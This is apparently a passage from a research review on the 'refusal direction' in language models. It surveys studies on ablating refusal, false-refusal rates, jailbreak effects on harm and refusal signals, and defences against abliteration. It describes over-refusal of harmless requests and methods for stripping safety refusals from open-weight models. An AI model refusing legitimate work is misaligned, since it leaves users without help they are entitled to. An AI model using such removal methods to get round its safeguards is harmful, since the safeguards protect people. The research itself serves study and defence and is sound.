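Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so refusal and harm are strongly associated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear erasure always requires a choice when two yes/no labels are associated. Here, the labels can be whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it.

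Suppose an edit removes every linear trace of refusal among harmful requests and also among harmless ones. Refused and answered requests then have the same average at each level of harm, which we can call H for harmful requests and B for harmless ones. If a share p of refused requests and a share q of answered requests are harmful, the overall averages are

refused: pH + (1 − p)B

answered: qH + (1 − q)B

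Hiding refusal across the whole set requires these to be equal, so (p − q)(H − B) = 0. Since p and q differ, H must equal B, so the linear signal for harm is gone too. An eraser that hides refusal across all requests must therefore either destroy that signal or leave a trace of refusal among equally harmful requests.

An ordinary ablation can remove part of a model's representation of harm while leaving part of its representation of refusal. Suppose harm lies along (1, 0), refusal lies along (0, 1), and harmful requests make up 90 per cent of the refused prompts and 10 per cent of the answered ones. The difference in means is then (0.8, 1). Ablating it leaves the harm vector with 78 per cent of its length and the refusal vector with 62 per cent. The two remainders point in opposite directions and cancel in the difference between the refused and answered averages, so a linear probe trained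 on the whole set would not detect refusal.

He et al. tested LEACE, a method for linearly erasing a concept, on image models rather than language models. In chest X-rays, a chest tube is associated with a collapsed lung. After they used LEACE to erase the tube, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They then modified LEACE to remove the difference within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. This recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for the diagnosis had lost under LEACE. The equivalent for refusal is to estimate the direction from refused and answered requests that are equally harmful. A probe could still predict refusal fairly well afterwards from the remaining information about harm, but that is desirable if the model is meant to keep recognising harm.

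### Scores before and after ablation

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on all 13 models before and after removing the refusal direction. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, WinoGrande tests common sense, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA has questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The changes below are in percentage points.

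| Test | Largest model of each family (5) | All 13 models | Models whose score fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | −1.4 to +0.1 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 |
| ARC | −0.4 to +0.7 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 |
| WinoGrande | −1.3 to +0.1 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 8 |
| GSM8K | −0.7 to +1.5 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.5 to −1.0 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 |

Most changes outside TruthfulQA are small enough to be noise, but more scores fell than rose on every test, so a slight general loss is more likely than none. The clearest exception to the small changes is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. The researchers also rejected any candidate direction whose ablation noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, which favours small losses.

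TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models after ablation, by 3.2 points on average. If ablation had no effect and the models were independent, all 13 scores would fall by chance about once in 8,000 times. Models from the same family are not independent, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance.

The fall in TruthfulQA scores may be a direct result of removing refusal. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer often rejects the question's premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B denied that it does. After the ablation, the model suggested reasons for keeping the secret. Rejecting a false premise is similar to refusing, and Lim and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals and for declining flawed questions overlap. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which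 fine-tuning a model to stop refusing lowered its TruthfulQA score. Fine-tuning doesn't ablate a direction, so the score may fall however refusal is removed.

A better direction reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference in means with directions that they had optimised partly to preserve the model's output on harmless prompts:

| Model | TruthfulQA, unedited | Loss with difference in means | Loss with optimised direction |
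| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimised directions cut the loss by 40 per cent on average and stopped refusals about as well. That part of the loss was therefore avoidable and came from the estimate of the direction. The rest could be unavoidable, or a further search might reduce it.

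### Ablating, subtracting and strengthening

In all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, subtracting a fixed multiple of the refusal direction changed responses to harmless instructions more than ablating the direction did, although both edits stopped refusals about equally well. They had each unedited model answer 100 such instructions, then measured how much probability the edited versions gave to the same words. In Llama-3 8B, the geometric mean probability per token was 82 per cent before any edit, 81 per cent after ablation and 64 per cent after subtraction. In Gemma 2B, the figures were 78, 73 and 43 per cent.

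This follows from the overlap formula. Ablation changes the projection onto another feature s by −c(r·x), which is small when the prompt has little refusal signal. Subtracting αr changes it by −cα on every prompt. The subtraction also leaves harmless prompts with a projection onto r far below anything the model normally produces.

Strengthening refusal raises the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, held latents linked to refusal at a fixed high value while Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered prompts. They report that raising the value of either of the two latents they examined in Llama led to more refusals of unsafe prompts, but also to more refusals of safe prompts and lower benchmark scores. One latent preserved the scores better than the other for the same gain in refusals, so the choice of direction matters here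 too.

This doesn't show that removing refusal through latents would do as much harm. Fixing a latent at a high value adds its vector to the activation even on benchmark questions, which give no reason to refuse. Setting the latent to zero would change nothing on prompts where it was already inactive.

### Reasoning models

Removing refusal seems to reduce performance more in models that reason before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four reasoning models on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles). Scores fell after ablation in ten of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent in relative terms, so a model that had solved 60 per cent of the problems would then solve between 42 and 57 per cent. The researchers interpret this as partial entanglement between refusal and general ability.

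Some of the loss may have other causes. For these benchmarks, the researchers computed the direction by averaging over the whole chain of thought, using prompts that the models refused and prompts that they answered. Chains of thought that lead to a refusal differ from those that lead to an answer in many other ways, such as how much planning they contain. The researchers chose the layer by how well ablation worked and whether the model still finished its replies coherently, but they did not describe a check on harmless prompts like the one Arditi and colleagues used. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a loss there could come from a few answers.

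Small disturbances also do more harm in long answers. An edit that causes one unrecoverable mistake per 50,000 tokens would almost never affect a one-token multiple-choice answer, but it would ruin about 18 per cent of 10,000-token solutions. The reasoning tests may therefore reveal damage that also occurs in ordinary chat models but rarely affects their short answers.

Ablation had its most visible side effect in GPT-OSS-20B. On 24 harmful prompts that all four models normally refuse, the unedited model left 2.4 per cent of its replies unfinished. After the researchers ablated a direction estimated at the end of the prompt, it left 39.9 per cent unfinished, some of them because the reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. When they ablated the chain-of-thought direction instead, it left only 4.1 per cent unfinished. In the other three models, the share of unfinished replies did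 not exceed 2.7 per cent after either ablation. The two directions had fairly low cosine similarity in all four models, so a reasoning model's "refusal direction" and the side effects of removing it both depend on where one measures the direction.

Whether refusal can be removed without changing anything else may also depend on how the model reaches it. Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, cut off its chains of thought after each sentence, and had it continue ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences determined whether the model refused in most cases, and often the first sentence was enough. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became predictable only gradually. If refusal in that model develops through the same process as the rest of its reasoning, an edit that acts on every token has more chances to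 disturb both.

### Moral judgment

Arithmetic and science questions test abilities that have little to do with refusing. Reblitz-Richardson tested a more closely related ability, moral judgment, after removing the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, and it fell further as the edit removed more of the refusal direction. Ablating random directions left accuracy at 0.747 on average, with a spread of 0.007. In OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.73.

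The overlap formula would not have predicted this difference. Just before Llama's reply, the directions for refusing and for moral judgment have a cosine of 0.08, so ablating one should leave 99.4 per cent of the other. OLMo's cosine is slightly higher, at 0.10, yet its loss was much smaller. The damage in Llama must have had another cause. Reblitz-Richardson attributes it to the broad moral content that affects Llama's refusals and to how early in the network refusal is determined. Ablating at an early layer can change moral information before the model uses it for a judgment, even if the two final directions are almost perpendicular.

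In OLMo, a linear probe could still decode moral content with 100 per cent accuracy after the ablation. This is weaker evidence than the judgments themselves, because a newly trained probe can use larger weights to compensate for a feature that has shrunk to 91 or even 64 per cent of its strength. The model's later layers have fixed weights and can't compensate in this way.

### Is there a subspace specific to safety?

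In five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no subspace of weights or activations that was specific to safety. This result, reported in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, seems incompatible with a single refusal direction.

Most of their experiments concern weights. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful replies and measured how much of each resulting weight change lay in that subspace. The share was about the same for both, and similar to the share in random subspaces of equal size. Keeping only the part of the change inside the candidate subspace preserved more of its effect than keeping an equal part along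 random directions, but this held for both mathematical skill and harmfulness. The subspace seems to contain directions along which any change has a large effect.

In a second experiment, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the part of the weight change in the supposed safety subspace reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. If safety had its own subspace, mathematical skill should have been preserved. In a third experiment, the researchers compared the main directions of different weight changes. Harmful fine-tuning had more in common with mathematical fine-tuning than with the original safety training.

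They also compared activations on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. For each set, they kept the main directions that accounted for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. If A and B are matrices whose columns are those directions, the overlap is

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of AᵀB) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap between two subspaces is 1 if one contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

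High overlap between the subspaces spanned by harmless and harmful activations doesn't rule out a refusal direction. Suppose harmless prompts have activations (a, −1) and harmful prompts have (a, 1), where a ranges evenly from −10 to 10 in both sets. Each set spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, yet the second coordinate separates the sets perfectly. That coordinate accounts for only 3 per cent of the total squared length, so a researcher who keeps just enough directions to account for 90 per cent would drop it and still find an overlap of 1. Ablating it would remove the entire difference between the sets and leave 97 per cent of the squared length in place.

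Refusal directions in real models may have low variance. Reblitz-Richardson found that those in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B are in the lowest tenth of directions by variance. The models Ponkshe and colleagues studied could differ, but comparing the directions with the most energy would probably miss a low-variance signal.

The weight experiments are compatible with a single refusal direction for another reason. Safety training can change how a model recognises danger, follows instructions and phrases its replies, and these changes can involve many weights that also serve other purposes. Their combined effect on refusal could still pass through one direction. Arditi and colleagues studied the effect of blocking that direction, which can be easy even when the training changes studied by Ponkshe and colleagues are hard to separate from everything else the model learned.

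Their results are relevant to what "removing refusal" means. Blocking the direction leaves the model's other safety training in place, along with anything that training shares with general ability. Undoing the training would probably affect much more.

### Could standard benchmarks detect the damage?

Most scores barely changed in Arditi and colleagues' tests, but substantial damage to a single feature can have little effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. When the feature is present, the readout is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ablation lowers the mean but doesn't change the standard deviation. Suppose also that one question in 20 depends on the feature, and that the model gets the question wrong whenever the layer fails to detect the feature.

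| What ablation removes | Readout left | Times the feature is missed | Fall in the test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.6% | – |
| One direction, cosine 0.3 | 0.91 | 2.0% | 0.1 points |
| One direction, cosine 0.6 | 0.64 | 24% | 1.2 points |
| Five directions, cosine 0.3 each | 0.55 | 40% | 2.0 points |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 75 per cent accuracy the standard error of a score is about 1.2 points. A model that missed the feature a quarter of the time might therefore show no clear drop in score, and a feature that rarely matters in the test could be lost entirely without a detectable change.

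The questions also poorly test the features most at risk, which are probably those close to refusal in meaning, such as recognising that information is missing, admitting a limitation or noticing harm. MMLU and ARC always include a correct answer among the options, so a model's score doesn't fall if it stops admitting that it can't answer. Gemma-2-9B often stopped admitting this when Joad, Hawasly and colleagues ablated a safety direction. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing this behaviour, and it is the only test on which every model did worse. None of the five tests measures calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or how a model behaves as an agent over a long task.

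The benchmarks may have missed further damage because of their prompt format. Arditi and colleagues ran them without the chat template, as a public leaderboard did at the time. But they had estimated the refusal direction at the template's tokens, where a chat model prepares its reply. If the direction has other functions at those tokens, benchmarks run without the template can't detect the loss of those functions.

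Net scores can also hide changes that cancel out. Reblitz-Richardson's single-layer edit to OLMo-3 raised refusals by only 16 in 100, although it changed 50 decisions. Accuracy scores could hide changed answers in the same way. Counting every answer that changes, and comparing that count with the effect of random directions of similar variance, would be more sensitive than comparing two averages.

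A more demanding test would use chat-formatted questions that depend on the features that overlap most with the refusal direction or feed into it in earlier layers. Unchanged answers to these questions would be much better evidence that only refusal had been removed than an unchanged MMLU score.

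## Can these findings reduce false refusals or make refusal harder to remove?

Developers who want fewer false refusals need to weaken one kind of refusal and leave the rest of the model alone, which is easier if refusal is separable from other features. But separability is a problem for developers who publish a model's weights, because anyone can then ablate the refusal direction. One way to prevent this is to tie refusal to features that the model needs.

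### A vector for false refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for a direction that controls false refusals only. They computed a difference in means between 128 harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and 128 ordinary harmless ones. Ablating this vector, w, in Llama-2 7B stopped most false refusals but also almost half of the correct ones. They therefore removed its overlap with the usual refusal direction r before ablating it:

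w′ = w − λ(r·w)r

With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to r. Suppose r is (1, 0), w is (0.8, 0.6) and a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 1). Ablating w lowers the projection onto r from 5 to 1.32. w′ points along (0, 1), so ablating it instead leaves the projection at 5.

The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-2 7B answered. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that even strong models often refuse, and the XSTest column covers 66 safe prompts that this model was especially likely to refuse.

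| Direction ablated | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hard safe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Usual refusal direction, r | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False-refusal vector, w | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Corrected vector, w′ | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

The paper's main results for the corrected vector give 5.4 per cent instead of 3.1 per cent and 42.4 per cent instead of 57.6 per cent, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Across five models, compliance with the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard rose by 13 to 51 percentage points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by less than 4. But the vectors came from other OR-Bench-Hard prompts. On OKTest, a different set of harmless prompts, compliance changed by between −1 and +6 points. Much of what the vectors capture may therefore be specific to one style of prompt.

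Lowering λ leaves some of the overlap in place and makes the model more permissive. With λ = 1, Llama-2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With λ = 0.8 it answered but warned that the procedure could harm the fish's health, and with λ = 0.6 it gave instructions. Compliance with harmful requests also rose as λ fell, quickly in three models and slowly in Llama-2 13B. False and correct refusals therefore seem more separate in some models than in others.

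### Steering only some inputs

Strengthening refusal on every input makes false refusals more common. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a comparison of steering methods, refusal steering raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points, with little or no loss in general knowledge or arithmetic.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a test. A condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that the model should refuse, and a behaviour vector v represents refusal:

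x′ = x + αv if the prompt's activation matches c closely enough

x′ = x otherwise

The method checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and then applies the result to every token of the reply. A mistake in the check therefore affects the whole answer.

*HARC* tested this method, known as CAST, against four kinds of jailbreak. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average success rate of the jailbreaks from 43 to 36 per cent but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 11 to 28 per cent. The model's score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 74 to 58 per cent. That score would not have changed if CAST's check had never mistaken an arithmetic problem for a harmful request. CAST is very sensitive to its settings, so better ones might have reduced the damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, both the benefit and the damage were smaller.

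SCANS, another conditional method, uses a classifier to decide whether to steer the model towards refusal or away from it. Wang and colleagues compared its published results for Llama-2 7B with those of their corrected false-refusal vector. The model answered 91.8 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts with SCANS and 85.2 per cent with the vector. It answered 6.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts with SCANS and none with the vector. Its MMLU score was 40.5 with SCANS and 47.2 with the vector, close to the unedited model's 47.6.

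*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no check with a constraint on the edit itself:

x′ = x + αMPx

The matrix P removes the directions that harmless activations occupy, and M maps what remains to a shift towards refusal. Suppose harmless prompts have activations (a, 0) and harmful ones (a, 1), where a varies with the topic. P keeps only the second coordinate, so Px is (0, 0) for every harmless prompt and (0, 1) for every harmful one. The edit therefore changes only the activations of harmful prompts. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the same constraint to models that accept images.

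If the constraint holds exactly, the method can increase refusals of harmful requests without changing refusals of harmless ones, so it can't correct the false refusals the model already makes. In practice, harmless activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so P has to ignore the smallest variations or it would remove everything. If the harmless prompts leave out questions such as how to kill a Python process, the edited model may treat those questions as harmful. But including them makes P remove part of the harm signal if the model represents alarming words along some of the same directions as harm.

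### Changing the replies that models learn from

Kim and Kim reduced false refusals by training Llama-3.1-8B on reasons for refusing without a stock apology. Their further experiments suggest a fixed opening causes much of the problem, whatever it says. The model answered 71 per cent of the safe XSTest questions when trained on the reasons alone, 39 per cent when the apology came before each reason, and 44 per cent when "Thank you for asking!" did. It answered 55 per cent when the training data used 15 different refusal statements, and 60 per cent when the original apology was moved to the end.

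One explanation is that the model learns to produce the opening apology whenever certain words appear. To test this, Kim and Kim added the apology only to training replies for requests that contained a particular word. With "steal", compliance with harmless questions containing that word fell from 64 to 52 per cent, whereas attaching the apology to other words didn't lower it. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance fell from 60 to 36 per cent but also fell to 42 per cent when the apology was attached to any of the other four words. In a related test, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from training requests and found that, in the model's activations, wrongly refused prompts lay closer to the remaining, harmless wording than answered prompts did.

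Training on reasons that named the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", led the model to answer 80 per cent of the safe questions, compared with 66 per cent for reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behavior". The model complied with 4 to 5 per cent of harmful requests after training on specific reasons and 2 to 3 per cent after training on generic ones. Leaving out the apology changed the average score on six ability tests by less than a point in both Llama and Mistral, and success rates on four jailbreak benchmarks were similar with and without it.

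*LatentGuard* (2025) warns that models trained to justify their safety decisions often refuse harmless requests over nonexistent risks. The justifications in the training data therefore need to be based on real dangers.

### Longer and more varied refusals

Most chat models phrase their refusals in much the same way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90 per cent of refusals were explicit and only 3 per cent began with an explanation. This uniformity may help explain why one direction controls so many refusals.

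Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to the training signal from the first token of each refusal. When refusals begin alike, these signals point in similar directions and concentrate refusal in a few dimensions. More varied openings could spread refusal across more dimensions, raising its stable rank (the total squared strength along all axes divided by the squared strength along the strongest one). Refusals with a higher stable rank were harder to remove by ablation.

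In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary replies and 4,289 longer refusals. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refused, then explained the ethical reason. They tested the models with a weight edit equivalent to ablating the refusal direction.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after ablation | MMLU, before → after ablation |
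| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100% → 20.7% | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, longer refusals | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, longer refusals | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer refusals | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by about a point. In two of the three models, ablation then damaged the trained version much more than it had damaged the original. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become "more intertwined with general model functionality".

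Some of the apparent robustness may come from incoherent replies, which a judge that sorts replies into safe and unsafe may count as refusals. After ablation, 10.9 per cent of the fine-tuned Llama model's replies were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of them as refusals, the model would still have refused about 82 per cent of the requests.

It is less clear that the longer replies spread refusal over more dimensions. The tests estimated the direction at the end of the prompt, but these models write an overview before they refuse. The difference in means at that point might capture preparation for the overview, and a direction that controls the later refusal could still exist. The tests also compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, which doesn't separate the effect of longer refusals from that of additional safety training. The researchers also cite the distance between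 the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which ablation reduced less in the fine-tuned models. But in Llama-2 the remaining distance was smaller in the fine-tuned model, which still refused, than in the original, which mostly didn't (61 versus 83), so distance alone can't explain the result.

Longer refusals might also reduce false ones, since Kim and Kim found fewer false refusals when the refusal statement came later in the reply. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure false refusals, and Kim and Kim didn't test ablation.

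### Coupling refusal to harm

*HARC* ties refusal to the recognition of harm. The researchers first examined how jailbreaks affect the model's refusal and harm signals. Giving the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewriting the request weakened the harm signal, and disguising it as code weakened both. With the first two kinds of jailbreak, the harm signal returned while the model was writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

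The training therefore acts on both the prompt and the reply. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between a later template token's activation and the refusal direction. The losses are

harmful prompts: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless prompts: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

where m is a target. If m is 0.5, a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. The same losses apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two more terms train the model to write refusals and to preserve its output on harmless prompts. No term links the two signals directly, but the training strengthens both on the same prompts, and the directions became more parallel in the trained layers.

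The table compares *HARC* with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. CoCoNot is a second test of false refusals, and the last column averages five ability tests.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | XSTest false refusals | CoCoNot false refusals | Average ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
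| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |

These results show that models can become more resistant to jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from the coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning lacked both the coupling and the term that preserves output on harmless prompts. Requests disguised as code remained the main weakness, succeeding 29 per cent of the time in Llama and 34 per cent in Qwen. Those requests produce almost no harm or refusal signal for the training to strengthen.

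*HARC* gives little protection against someone who can change the weights. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it, which the researchers attribute to their change to the model being narrow. They didn't test directional ablation. If the harmfulness and refusal directions have become more parallel, ablating the refusal direction should remove more of the harmfulness direction, so a successful ablation might also leave the model less able to recognise harm.

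### Reading harm without relying on refusal

The detector Latent Guard takes the activation at the last token of a request and checks whether it is closer to the model's cluster for harmful requests or the one for harmless requests. If the request looks harmful, the system can cut off the reply.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. On prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen2, Latent Guard was correct 75 per cent of the time and Llama Guard 17.8 per cent. Across different kinds of jailbreak, Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard or better. It was especially good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. But detecting a false refusal doesn't produce an answer, so a developer would have to combine the detector with something like conditional steering.

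The harm signal largely survives fine-tuning that removes refusal, so Latent Guard can keep working afterwards. But anyone with the weights can choose not to run it. Latent Guard may also miss some jailbreaks, because it checks the prompt for the harm signal, and in *HARC*, rewriting a request or disguising it as code weakened that signal. Checking the reply as well could catch many of the rewritten requests.

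A harm detector can also score well by relying on a few telltale words. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones at least about 90 per cent of the time even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. Latent Guard's results on persuasion prompts and falsely refused prompts are more convincing, because both kinds of prompt are likely to mislead a detector that relies on such words.

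### Correcting a model after hardening it

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make refusal harder to remove by weakening the signal from which others estimate its direction. They measure how well the difference in means separates harmful from harmless prompts:

d = (gap between the two average projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

When each variance is 1, averages of 6 and 1 give a d of 12.5, while averages of 3.2 and 3 give 0.02. The training lowers d in many layers while teaching the model to keep its own correct refusals and answers. After ablation, Qwen2.5-7B's average harm score (from 0 to 1) was 0.05 with this training and 0.80 without it. False refusals rose only from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent, and MMLU hardly changed.

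Across eight models, *INSEP* had the best average score for combined safety and usefulness among seven defences. Harm scores alone aren't enough to judge a defence, because another one reduced harm to 0.003 in Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86 per cent of harmless prompts. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their tests they estimated the refusal direction from prompts much like those used in training, and that nobody searched for a new direction in the hardened model.

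Hardening refusal this way could interfere with legitimate efforts to correct it. Wang and colleagues' method needs a good estimate of the refusal direction to protect correct refusals, and *INSEP* makes that estimate worse. *INSEP* could also weaken linear detectors, which fail when harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation. Latent Guard might still work because it reads an earlier token than the one *INSEP* trains on, but this is untested.

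The best evidence that entanglement makes later edits more damaging comes from the models with longer refusals. Ablation lowered MMLU by about 5 points in two of those models, compared with about 1 point in the originals. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a similar problem in reasoning models that nobody had deliberately hardened. But the aim in these experiments was to remove refusal altogether, and correcting false refusals may need a much smaller change. *HARC* provides contrary evidence, since it reduced false refusals while tying refusal more closely to harm, and its narrow change to the model was easy to reverse.

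Developers can avoid much of the difficulty if they keep the original weights. Both *INSEP* and *HARC* train a small set of additional weights, so a developer can remove them, correct the original model and harden it again. Someone who has only the hardened model may not be able to do this. A hospital that needed it to discuss overdoses, for example, might find the false refusals as hard to remove as the correct ones.
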